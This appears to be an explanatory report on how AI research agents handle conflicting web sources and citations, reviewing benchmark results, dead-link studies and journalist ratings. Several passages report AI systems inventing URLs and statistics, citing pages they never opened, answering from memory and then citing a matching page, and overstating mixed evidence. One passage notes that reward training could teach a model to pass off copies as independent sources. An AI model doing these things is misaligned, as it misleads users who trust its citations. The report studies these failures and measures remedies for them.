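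| System | Correct | Declined | Ran out of searches | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 40.8% | 1.5% | 53.0% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium reasoning | 68.2% | 8.8% | 5.5% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning | 55.0% | 26.2% | 0.0% | 18.8% |
| Search-R1 | 51.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Search-R1, a small research model trained with rewards for correct final answers, never declined to answer, perhaps because that kind of training gives no reward for answering "I don't know".

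GPT-5 mini was rarely wrong at the high reasoning setting, but more than half of its runs ended without an answer. Bad evidence only partly explains this, because the model also ran out of searches in 32.0% of runs where every page was true. Most users would probably prefer an agent that stopped much earlier and told them what the conflict was.

Rousseau and colleagues combined these outcomes into one score. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Declining or running out of searches earns 1 − ρ, where

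ρ = share of trustworthy-looking pages × share of relevant pages × share of true pages

If half the pages are false and the pages have no other faults, ρ is 0.5 and declining earns 0.5. To maximise its expected score, an agent should then answer only if it has more than a 50% chance of being right. If all the pages are good, declining earns nothing and the agent should always answer. A real agent doesn't know ρ, and the right threshold also depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. But the score still rewards an agent for recognising when its evidence is poor.

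The test was easier than the web in one respect, because an agent could find the truth by looking for agreement between pages. The true pages all drew on the same correct evidence, and the researchers didn't try to make the false ones agree with each other. Relying on agreement is risky on the web, where copies of a false claim agree too. Memory also raised some of the scores. GPT-5 mini at medium reasoning got 60% right on one of the two sets of questions even when every relevant page was false.

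Neither test includes Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 or any other model released since September 2026. The October test of double counting included such models, but it didn't require them to notice a conflict or judge a source themselves.

### Organising a disagreement

To report a dispute, an agent has to work out which pages take the same side and why. Yuan and colleagues built the ConfRAG dataset to test this. It has 1,814 questions, with an average of 9.58 web pages each. For 1,037 of the questions (57.2%), the pages explicitly contradict each other. For example, on whether people with a cold should avoid dairy, one page advises avoiding it because a protein in milk can increase mucus, while two others say there is no need.

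The researchers gave each model five of the pages and asked it to sort them by the answer they supported, state each answer, and list the reasons behind it. They scored all three tasks from 0 to 1. Five volunteers did the same for 150 of the questions.

| | Sorting the pages | Stating the answers | Giving the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.466 | 0.448 | 0.157 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.459 | 0.362 | 0.114 |
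| Volunteers | 0.691 | 0.510 | 0.275 |

Some of the gap in sorting comes from failures to follow instructions. A model scored zero if it left out a page or put one in two groups, and GPT-4.1 produced a valid grouping only 76.3% of the time. Its average over valid groupings alone would be about 0.61 (0.466 / 0.763), which is much closer to the volunteers' score.

Even people scored low on answers and reasons because the scoring program looked for set keywords and missed correct answers that were worded differently. The comparison with people is therefore more informative than the scores themselves, and it suggests that these models, both from 2025, were much worse at explaining a disagreement than at stating the competing answers. A user who learns only that "some sources advise against dairy" can't judge whether the advice has any basis.

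The models also did worse as the number of positions grew. GPT-4.1's score for stating the answers fell from 0.48 with two positions to 0.32 with four. It was also told how many groups to make. An agent on the web has to work that out itself, and could easily merge two positions that differ in an important condition.

### Adding information about the publisher

One way to help a model choose between conflicting pages is to give it the background that a lateral reader would look up. Ge and colleagues tested this with CONFACT, a dataset of 611 claims from fact-checkers for which a Google search returned both supporting and opposing pages. The models had to answer a yes-or-no question about whether each claim was true.

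For background, the researchers used ratings of publishers from Media Bias/Fact Check. In one version, they added a publisher's credibility to the score that decided which passages the model would read:

ranking score = relevance + β × credibility

where β sets how much credibility counts. In another, they left the ranking alone and put a description of the publisher next to each passage. The table shows the share of correct answers when the models answered directly:

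| Method | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| No background | 71.4% | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Credibility used in ranking | 67.8% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Description next to each passage | 73.2% | 79.2% | 79.9% |

Descriptions helped a little, but using credibility in the ranking made the results worse. Ge and colleagues suggest that the most credible sites don't always have the most relevant passages. A description leaves the evidence in place, and the model can then give it more or less weight.

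These results are less impressive than they look because 486 of the 611 claims were false. A program that always answered "no" would have been right 79.5% of the time, more often than most of the models. The researchers also calculated macro-F1, which gives true and false claims equal weight. They report that Llama 3.1 gained ten points on this score, but their results table shows gains of only about two to three points when the model answers directly with and without descriptions.

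People found these claims difficult too. Four language researchers, who each judged 10 of 20 claims, were right about half the time and often answered "unsure". Publisher ratings made almost no difference to their accuracy. The sample is very small, but the result contrasts with the 98% and 93% in the Synthetic Web test, where several true articles confirmed each answer.

### Requiring corroboration

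Developers can also give the agent a procedure for handling conflicts. The simplest is a vote, in which the model judges each passage separately and the most common verdict wins. In the tests by Ge and colleagues, voting was right for 79.5% to 79.9% of the 611 claims. But its macro-F1 was only about 46, close to the 44 a program would get by always answering "no". Voting evidently rejected nearly every claim, including the true ones.

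They also tried a method closer to a debate, in which the model wrote an answer and its reasons for each passage, with a description of the publisher, and then compared the reasons to reach a verdict. Compared with answering directly without background, this raised Llama 3.1's accuracy from 71.4% to 76.8% but lowered Qwen 2's from 78.4% to 67.9% and Mistral's from 77.6% to 66.6%. A misleading page may contain many reasons that merely sound good, and a debate can help only if the model can tell them from good ones.

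Prompting models to corroborate claims has worked better, but it doesn't solve the problem. Chen, Ren and colleagues told three models to examine their sources and check claims against other pages, among other precautions. The success rate of misleading pages fell from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7. Cattan and colleagues found that models gave significantly better answers when prompted to consider what kind of conflict they faced. This is plausible because a model that recognises a page as outdated need not present it as one side of a debate.

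Shah and Ozgur suggest that software could enforce such checks instead of relying on the model to follow an instruction, though they didn't test this. For example, the software could hold back the final answer until the agent had recorded two pages with separate origins for its main claim. It would need an exception for facts that only one source can provide, such as a company's own prices. There, the agent could record that it had looked for a second source and why it didn't find one.

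Developers can also train a model to handle conflicts better. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, score an answer by asking six questions in order:

1. Does the main claim cite a relevant page?
2. Do at least two cited pages support it?
3. Do those pages have separate origins?
4. If the pages conflict, does the answer acknowledge it?
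5. Does it say which sources disagree? (If the pages agree, does it claim no more than they support?)
6. Does it weigh the conflicting sources by authority, date and consistency?

The score is the number of the first question that the answer fails, or 7 if it passes them all. The researchers trained a small model to score answers, then used its scores to train Qwen3-8B to write better answers from a fixed set of pages. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as a separate judge, the average score rose from 2.83 to 4.19. The share of answers that scored at least 5 rose from 19.1% to 40.2%.

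The training seems to have made the answers better at handling conflicts, but the scoring doesn't check whether an answer is true. An honest answer also can't get a perfect score when all the available pages come from one origin, because it can't get past the third question. A model trained on these scores might therefore learn to present copies as independent sources. The researchers checked for this by separately identifying the questions whose pages all came from one origin.

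### A worked example

The following example is invented. On Saturday 5 December 2026, a haulier asks an agent whether a 30-tonne lorry with four axles can cross Karsten Bridge on Monday. The agent finds four pages:

| Date | Page | Weight limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March 2026 | The road authority's order | 18 tonnes from 1 April "until further notice", because the bridge needs repairs |
| 5 June 2026 | An engineering firm's page about the bridge | 10 tonnes per axle |
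| 20 October 2026 | A local newspaper | The repairs are finished and the limit "goes back up to 40 tonnes", according to the contractor |
| 23 October 2026 | A hauliers' association | 40 tonnes, with the same quotation and a link to the newspaper |

The agent could work through them like this:

1. **Define the question.** The haulier needs to know the total weight that the bridge allows on 7 December.
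2. **Look for a conflict that isn't real.** The engineering firm gives a limit per axle, which can apply alongside either total limit. Its page therefore doesn't conflict with the others.
3. **Count the origins.** The association took its figure from the newspaper, so the contractor is the only origin of the 40-tonne limit.
4. **Ask who could know.** The contractor knows whether the repairs are finished, but only the road authority can change the limit. Its order is older than the news report, but "until further notice" means that it applies until the authority lifts it. The contractor may have been describing a plan.
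5. **Search for the missing record.** The agent looks for an order that lifts the 18-tonne limit and finds none. It then tries to open the authority's register of current orders and gets an error. The authority may have lifted the limit without the agent being able to find the order.
6. **Compare the costs of a mistake.** Suppose a detour costs €100 and the fine for an overweight lorry is €3,000. If p is the probability that the 18-tonne limit still applies, crossing has a lower expected cost only if 3,000p < 100, so p has to be below about 3.3%. One remark by a contractor isn't nearly enough to establish that, and possible damage to the bridge is a further reason for caution.

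The agent can now prefer the official order, report the conflict and admit what it couldn't check:

> I suggest taking another route on Monday. The road authority's order of 12 March 2026 bans vehicles over 18 tonnes from Karsten Bridge "until further notice". On 20 October, a local newspaper quoted the repair contractor as saying that the limit "goes back up to 40 tonnes", but I found no official order lifting the ban and couldn't open the authority's register of current orders. The limit may have changed, and the authority could confirm it if you need to use the bridge.

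If the register had opened and listed an order from 25 October that raised the limit to 40 tonnes, the agent could have answered "yes", cited that order and added the limit per axle.

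## Whether a cited page supports the claim

The haulier who asked about Karsten Bridge can check the agent's advice by opening the road authority's order, but only if the citation is good. The address might not exist, or it might lead to a page about another bridge, or to the right order but with a different weight limit from the one the agent gave. If the agent had repeated the contractor's remark without citing the newspaper, the haulier would have no source to check.

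An evaluator therefore has to check whether each address exists, whether the page is on the topic, whether it supports the claim, and whether every claim that needs a citation has one. An answer can do well on one of these checks and badly on another. None of them shows whether a claim is true. For example, the letting agency's post from 2017 fully supports the false claim that the deposit limit is three months' rent.

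### Precision and recall

Researchers usually report two scores, which *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) traces to ALCE, a 2023 test by Gao and colleagues. Definitions vary a little from study to study, but a common version is:

citation recall = claims that their cited pages fully support / claims that need a citation

citation precision = citations whose page supports at least part of the claim / all citations

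Suppose an agent gives the tenant this invented answer:

| Sentence | Pages cited | Relevant content of those pages |
|---|---|---|
| The deposit limit is two months' rent. | Ministry | The limit |
| On 1 January it falls to one month's rent for unfurnished flats. | Newspaper, official gazette | The new limit in the newspaper, the date in the gazette |
| Landlords must return the deposit within 30 days. | Ministry | Nothing about returning deposits |
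| Half of all landlords keep part of it. | None | None |
| You may want to check your lease. | None | None |

The last sentence is advice and needs no citation, which leaves four claims. The cited pages fully support the first two, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. Of the answer's four citations, all but the second one to the ministry support at least part of their sentence, so precision is 3/4, or 75%.

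A stricter evaluator might require each page to support the whole sentence by itself. Only the first citation passes that test, so the score falls to 25%. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) criticises this scoring because it penalises an agent for combining sources, which a good report should often do.

The evaluator also has to decide which sentences need a citation. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) instructs its judging model to require citations for numbers, comparisons and other concrete facts, but not for transitions or summaries of claims already cited. A claim that needs a citation and lacks one gets zero for recall.

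An agent can get high citation precision by citing only a few claims. If it cites one claim correctly and leaves nine others uncited, its precision is 100% but its recall is 10%. *ResearcherBench* (2025) separately measures the share of cited claims that the pages support and the share of content that has citations. It calls the first share "faithfulness", although a page can support a claim even if the model didn't use it.

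### Addresses that never existed

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether cited URLs exist. It used reports already collected for *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a test of research agents, from ten systems by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The 2026 paper's abstract mentions 53,090 URLs, but the counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269. The larger number probably includes systems that the study left out.

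A program requested each address and recorded an error or a failed connection as a dead link. It made an exception for error code 403, which usually means that a site is blocking automated visitors. It then looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine. If the archive had a copy, the researchers classed the address as stale, and if not, as hallucinated. These are some of the results:

| System | Addresses | Dead | Dead, archived copy | Dead, no archived copy |
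|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |

Across the ten systems, 3.0% to 13.3% of cited URLs had no archived copy. Rao and colleagues call these rates lower bounds, partly because they didn't count blocked pages as dead. But gaps in the archive raise the rates, because a real page that the archive missed looks the same as an invented one.

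Some of the addresses counted as hallucinated could be real pages that died without being archived. The Internet Archive checked the Pew addresses and found that 16% were dead but had an archived copy, while 10% were dead and had none. If cited pages follow the same pattern, OpenAI Deep Research, with 6.6% of its links dead but archived, should have about another 4.1% that are real but dead and unarchived (6.6 × 10/16). That is more than the 3.5% counted as hallucinated, so this system may have invented no addresses. The same is true of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For Gemini Deep Research, unarchived dead links would explain only about 3 of the 13 percentage points counted as hallucinated.

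The archive probably holds a larger share of the pages that search engines return than of the web in general, so the true figure is likely between the two estimates. Gaps in the archive are less likely to explain the GPT-4o result, because if the model's dead links had once been real pages, the archive would almost certainly have had copies of some of them. A few may be real addresses that the program extracted wrongly, for example with a stray bracket at the end.

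Rao and colleagues also report that deep research agents invent web addresses at a higher rate than models with ordinary search (10.7% against 4.8%). This difference comes from Google's agent. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight search models.

In a second set of 168,021 addresses, from newer models answering experts' questions, between 4.2% and 9.4% of the links were dead, depending on the model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in medicine. But these addresses came from the search tools' records, which can include pages that the answer never cited. The percentages therefore seem to reflect how many dead pages remain in search indexes more than how often models invent links.

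Dead links are fairly easy to fix. A tool called urlhealth, 83 lines of Python, requests an address and checks a web archive if the server reports that the page doesn't exist. Three models wrote answers to 435 questions, ran the tool on their own citations and replaced the bad ones. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.

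The actual improvement is somewhat smaller than these figures indicate. The tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the addresses, mostly because sites blocked it. When the researchers opened 600 of these addresses in a real browser, 11% were dead. At that rate, GPT-5.1's share of dead links would rise by about 2 percentage points, to around 3%.

Developers could stop invented URLs more directly by letting the agent cite only URLs in its tool log, but neither method checks what is on the page.

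### Working links and unsupported claims

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked the content of cited pages in *Cited but Not Verified*. They had 14 models search the web and write reports with links. A program paired each citation with the sentences it belonged to and downloaded the cited page. To pass, the link had to work, and the page had to be on the same topic as the claim and support its facts. A language model judged topic and support. It failed a claim on support if the page contradicted the claim, didn't mention it or left it uncertain.

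| Model | Link works | On the topic | Supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

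For each of the 11 frontier models, more than 94% of the links worked, but the cited pages supported between 39% and 77% of the claims, depending on the model. The three open-weight models produced a report with valid citations for only 17% to 40% of the questions. GPT-5.4's links always worked and nearly always led to a page on the right subject, yet those pages didn't support more than half of its claims. A user who clicked a few links and glanced at the headlines would not notice the problem.

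The researchers then varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models. This table shows the share of claims that the cited pages supported:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

GPT-5.4's score fell by 62 percentage points and Claude's by 22, while links and relevance stayed above 92% for both. Onweller and colleagues attribute the falls to information overload, in which a model with more pages to combine is more likely to attach a fact to the wrong one. This explanation is plausible but only partly fits GPT-5.4's results. Half of its fall came between 2 and 10 calls, which isn't many pages for a model of this kind, and its score changed little from 10 to 100.

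### How the measurement could lower the scores

The program assigns each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. Writers often cite this way, with one reference at the end of a paragraph. But the rule also attaches citations to sentences they weren't meant to cover, and the paper describes no step for excluding sentences that need no citation.

The effect could be large. Suppose the cited pages support 90% of the sentences that carry a citation and 10% of the uncited ones before them. With one uncited sentence for every cited one, the score is (90 + 10)/2 = 50%, close to GPT-5.4's result. With three, it is (90 + 3 × 10)/4 = 30%. If a model writes longer paragraphs after more searching, its score will fall even if its citations are as good as before. Some of the uncited sentences will be faults because they state facts that no page supports, but these are failures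 of recall, which the score mixes with failures of precision.

Cutting off the page text may also have lowered the support scores. For the relevance test, the judge received only the first 5,000 characters of each page. The paper doesn't state whether the same limit applied to the support test. If it did, the judge received about half of an average web page, based on Anthropic's estimate of 2,500 tokens per page and roughly four characters per token. Claims from the second half would then fail, and a true support rate of 90% could be measured as 45%. Scores for long official reports would fall the most.

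The judge is probably a smaller problem. Onweller and colleagues adjusted it after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they don't report how often it agreed with people. If it wrongly rejected a fifth of the good citations and accepted no bad ones, a true rate of 90% would appear as 72%. GPT-5.4's lowest score of 16.7% would still mean a true rate of only about 21%.

The number of questions is also unclear. The paper gives 130, but success rates such as 83.3% and 16.7% are impossible with 130 questions. All 14 rates are possible with 30 questions, where these two would be 25 and 5 successes. The test of search depth may have used even fewer questions. Claude's scores at 50 and 70 calls would fit 30 of 49 claims and 29 of 47, and one report contains about that many claims (GPT-5 Mini made 1,272 claims in 30 reports, or about 42 each). Larger samples could give the same percentages,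 so the estimate for the search-depth test is only a guess.

Small samples make scores unreliable, though they don't bias them in one direction. With 47 claims, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, and more if the claims in a report tend to be right or wrong together, so Claude's scores from 50 calls onwards could all reflect the same underlying rate. GPT-5.4's total fall is too large for sampling error to explain, although the uncited sentences could have caused much of it.

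Earlier figures were much higher. Rao and colleagues put citation accuracy in DeepResearch Bench at 78% to 94%. That test judges each citation separately, so uncited sentences don't count against the system. It also covered different systems, including commercial research products from the first half of 2025. *DeepResearch Bench* reports that the agents from Google and OpenAI had notably lower citation accuracy than Perplexity's, although Google's had the most citations that passed, 111 per report.

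These higher figures have their own weaknesses. According to Rao and colleagues, DeepResearch Bench assumes that cited pages can be opened. If 18.5% of a system's links are dead and 80% of its readable pages support the claims they are cited for, only about 65% of its citations are useful to a reader. The score also depends on the task. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) rewrote the questions with stricter demands for facts and citations, and accuracy fell for most systems.

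The two tests are therefore compatible. The low scores from Onweller and colleagues are a poor estimate of how often a link fails to support the sentence next to it. But even on the more generous measure, 6% to 22% of citations failed, so a working link to a page on the right subject is still weak evidence for a particular number or date.

### Where the errors arise

Hirsch and colleagues traced errors to the model that introduced them, because a score for the finished report doesn't show a developer what to repair. Besides AI-Q and MS-Agent, they tested TrajectoryKit, the third-ranked open-source system, which uses the small model gpt-oss-20b at every stage. All three had poor citation recall: 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

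The method compares each model's output with what that model received, assuming that its input was correct. Suppose the orchestrator, the model that assembles the final report, gets notes with three facts about deposits. The ministry's page is the source for the two-month limit, and the newspaper and the gazette together are the source for next year's change. The third fact, that landlords must return deposits within 30 days, has no source. The orchestrator could then make four kinds of error:

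- It writes that the limit is three months, which nothing in the notes supports (hallucination).
- It repeats the 30-day rule, although the notes gave no source for it (uncited input reliance).
- It gives the two-month limit correctly but drops the citation to the ministry (uncited output).
- It describes next year's change, including the date, and cites only the newspaper (insufficient citations).

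A judging model, GPT-5 mini, checks for these error types in order. It looks for input passages that support a sentence, removes those without a citation, and then removes those whose citations the output omitted. The error type depends on the step at which the remaining passages no longer support the sentence. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, the judge's verdicts matched human labels 76% of the time.

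The researchers took 20 questions and sampled up to ten sentences per model for each. These are the shares with mistakes:

| Stage | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | not tested |
| Summaries of one page | not tested | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summaries of several pages | 62.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
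| Reporter's chapters | none | 61.6% | none |
| Orchestrator's report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Models made few mistakes when they read one page at a time but many when they combined pages. This makes MS-Agent's use of its weakest model as the searcher less worrying, because that model's summaries were almost always faithful to the page. However, the test doesn't count omissions as errors, so it doesn't show whether the summaries kept the date and the author's name.

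The researchers traced each error in the final report backward, starting with the orchestrator. If the orchestrator's sentence failed the check, they attributed the error to the orchestrator. If it passed, they moved back to the model that had supplied the supporting passage. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors arose in the orchestrator and nearly all the rest in the researcher model's notes. About 31% of all errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation errors.

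The share of errors attributed to the orchestrator is probably too high. If the researcher's note was wrong and the orchestrator also dropped its citation, the method counts the error only against the orchestrator. This overlap could be common, because AI-Q's researcher made mistakes in more than twice as many of its sentences as the orchestrator did. Still, the orchestrator writes the final text, so readers don't see any citation it drops.

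In MS-Agent, some final citations pointed to the reporter's internal notes instead of web pages, an error that ordinary software could prevent. TrajectoryKit's errors were worse, since 95% of them were hallucinations, often an invented statistic attached to a real source. Its reports still scored close to MS-Agent's on a general measure of report quality, so the measure is a poor guide to citation quality.

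Hirsch and colleagues then tried two simple fixes on AI-Q, using 50 questions. One replaced the researcher's notes with the original extracts from the cited pages, and the other added an instruction to the orchestrator: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations."

| Version of AI-Q | Recall | Precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
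| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Each fix raised recall by about 5 percentage points with almost no change in the quality of the report. The standard errors for recall are 3 to 4 points, so the gain could be partly chance, although precision rose too. The first fix also suits source criticism in general, because it gives the orchestrator the page's wording instead of another model's account of it. But after either fix, about 30% of the claims that needed support still lacked it.

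Another remedy is to compare each finished claim with its cited page. According to *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, small specialised programs such as MiniCheck match large models at judging whether a text supports a claim, and cost far less to run.

### News answers rated by journalists

Most of these studies used language models as judges, but the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC used journalists. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The journalists rated 2,709 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% and a significant problem with sources in 31%.

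Gemini accounts for much of the second figure. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. The average for the other three is about 18%. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it credited a broadcaster or other source incorrectly or in a way nobody could check. For example, it attributed an explanation of the Los Angeles fires to CBC News, but none of its five links led to CBC.

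The questions may have encouraged this. Each began with a request such as "Use CBC News sources where possible", and Gemini often seems to have complied by naming the broadcaster. The other assistants got the same request but rarely named it.

The journalists also found the faults that the automated tests check for. Perplexity wrote that the German news programme *Tagesschau* had described Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal, but the cited page contained no such description. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all produced links to pages that didn't exist, some of them on the broadcasters' own sites. A Norwegian broadcaster worried that readers would think it had deleted the articles. The Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that look thorough but support nothing.

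Perplexity found nothing on the Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. A lack of coverage doesn't support a claim either way, but a test of links and relevance would probably miss this mistake.

These percentages count answers, so they look worse than percentages of claims. If an answer makes ten claims and each has a 98% chance of being properly sourced, the chance of at least one badly sourced claim is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since they want AI companies to link to their work more prominently and regulators to step in. But a broadcaster's own journalists are among the people best placed to notice when an assistant misquotes it.

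On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in its earlier study (February 2025) to 37%. The German broadcaster DW's project page, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, mentions plans to continue the research on a rolling basis. But Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still gave the October 2025 figures, which describe free assistants from mid-2025, several generations behind the models in use by December 2026.

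## Whether the agent used the sources it reports

An agent can cite a page that exists and fully supports its claim without ever having opened it. It may have seen only a search snippet, or it may have remembered the answer from training and then looked for a page to match. A tenant who reads "according to the housing ministry" will probably assume that the agent got the figure by reading the ministry's page. The tool log can confirm that the agent opened the page, but not that the figure came from it.

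### Five relations to a source

An agent can have five relations to a page, and they can come apart. It can cite a page it never opened, or rely on one it doesn't cite. For the ministry's page, they mean the following:

| Relation | Meaning | What a complete tool log can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Returned by search | The page appeared in a list of results. | The query, the address and the snippet |
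| Opened | The agent requested the page and got text back. | The request, its time and the text, which may be an error message |
| Read in full | All of the page's text entered the model's input. | Whether the software shortened the text or replaced it with a summary |
| Relied on | The page's content helped to produce the answer. | Only whether the page could have had an effect |
| Cited | The answer names the page or links to it. | Whether the address matches one that the agent found |

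When an agent reports that it read a source in full, the log can be used to confirm that the full text reached the model, provided that it stores the text and not just the address. A model processes all the text in its input and can't skip a paragraph as a person can, but a given paragraph may still have no effect on the answer. In Claude Code, a smaller model usually reads the page and the main model gets only a summary, which the log should show.

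The log is more informative when an agent searches, opens pages and finds text in separate steps, as OpenAI's web search and the agent in *OpenResearcher* (2026) do. It then shows whether the agent saw only a search snippet, opened the page, or looked for a particular passage. But an agent that searches a page for "two months" may already have the figure and just want a sentence to cite.

Reliance is the hardest relation to establish because it depends on what the agent would have answered without the source, which a log doesn't record. Suppose the ministry's page and the encyclopedia both give two months, and the model could also have produced that figure from its training. The log would look the same whichever of the three the answer came from. Logs are more useful for ruling reliance out, because text that never reached the model can't have supplied the answer.

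### How often agents open the pages they cite

Few studies compare the sources an agent cites with its log. The most direct comparison comes from Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. They asked agents for research reports with citations and counted a cited link as opened if the agent had fetched that page at any point. These are the results for one set of 65 questions:

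| Agent | Links cited | Links opened |
|---|---|---|
| QUEST, an open research agent | 294 | 217 (74%) |
| OpenAI's Sol 5.6 | 611 | 169 (28%) |
| OpenAI's Luna 5.6 | 496 | 95 (19%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1,458 | 34 (2%) |

Luna worked almost entirely from search extracts with a median length of 585 characters. It opened none of the pages it cited in 45 of its 65 reports, and Sonnet opened none in 44 of its reports. QUEST's lead wasn't stable. On two other sets of questions, it opened only about 30% of the links it cited.

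Sonnet probably read more than the 2% figure suggests. The count includes only explicit fetches, but Anthropic's search tool returns page content along with the address, so Sonnet may have seen much of a page without opening it. "Opened" may therefore mean different things in different companies' logs.

Not opening pages has a cost. Singha Roy and colleagues were studying "smoothing", in which a report turns mixed or conditional evidence into a firm conclusion. They had Luna and Sonnet write reports again on 61 of the questions, with the full text of the originally cited documents in the input, with instructions to match each conclusion to the evidence, or with both. GPT-5 then judged how many of the main claims lacked an important qualification or had a worse fault:

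| Condition | Luna 5.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

The documents helped much more when the model also had instructions to look for limits and disagreements. GPT-5's scores are fairly rough. They matched one human judge's scores exactly on 56% of 73 claims and came within one point on 93%. But two people agreed with each other only slightly more often, and the improvement is large for both models.

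### Sources known at second hand

Scholars have an old convention for citing sources they haven't seen. A historian who knows a passage of Capella only from Ranke's quotation writes "Capella, cited in Ranke". Readers then know that the historian hasn't checked the original and that any misquotation may be Ranke's. If the historian cites Capella alone, both scholars appear to have read the original and found the same words there.

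An agent can follow the same rule. Suppose the newspaper's article on deposits mentions a university study which found that a third of landlords return deposits late, and the agent never opens the study. It should write "a university study, cited in the newspaper" and link to the article. Linking to the study would suggest that the agent had checked the study's sample and definitions, when it knows only what the journalist reported.

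A search snippet is a slightly different case because its words usually come from the page itself rather than from another author citing it, but the agent sees them without their context. "Cited in" would be the wrong label, and a more accurate note would be "from the search extract; page not opened". The same applies when the agent has read only a paper's abstract.

Under this rule, Luna would have had to attach a note to 401 of its 496 citations, and readers would soon stop noticing a warning that appeared so often. An agent would do better to open the pages it cites for its main claims and attach notes only to sources that it couldn't open or that matter little.

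### From a supporting citation to its origin

Even when an agent has opened the ministry's page and cites it for a claim the page supports, it may have learned the claim elsewhere. It could have learned the limit in training or from the encyclopedia, and cited the ministry because its page gave the same limit.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, supply the missing condition in their definition of citation faithfulness. A citation of document *a* for statement *s* is faithful if:

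- *a* is among the documents that the model retrieved,
- *a* supports *s*, and
- *a* had a causal effect on *s*.

They call the opposite case post-rationalization, in which the model answers from memory and then finds a document to cite. Their example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?" One retrieved document states that the capital is Berlin, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. Citing the nightlife document is a visible mistake, but a model that cites the other document gives the same answer and citation whether it used the document or remembered the answer from training. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) describes a similar problem in law, where a model can name a real and accurate authority that its verdict doesn't depend on.

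For a single, settled fact, it matters little to the tenant where the model got the answer if the ministry's page supports it, because the tenant can check it there. Lawyers often remember a rule and then look up the section to cite, and nobody accuses them of dishonesty. The order matters more when sources conflict, because an agent that starts with an answer can usually find a page that agrees with it. The citation then shows only that at least one page agrees, but the tenant may assume the agent searched without an answer in mind. The agent also shouldn't claim that it "found" the limit on the ministry's page if it only confirmed it there.

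Researchers can measure how often models answer from memory by changing a fact on the page. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took questions that a model had answered when given five passages. They picked a number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, and replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, usually moving dates by 18 to 40 years. They then asked again, taking the false number as a sign that the model had used the passages and the original number as a sign that it had used its memory.

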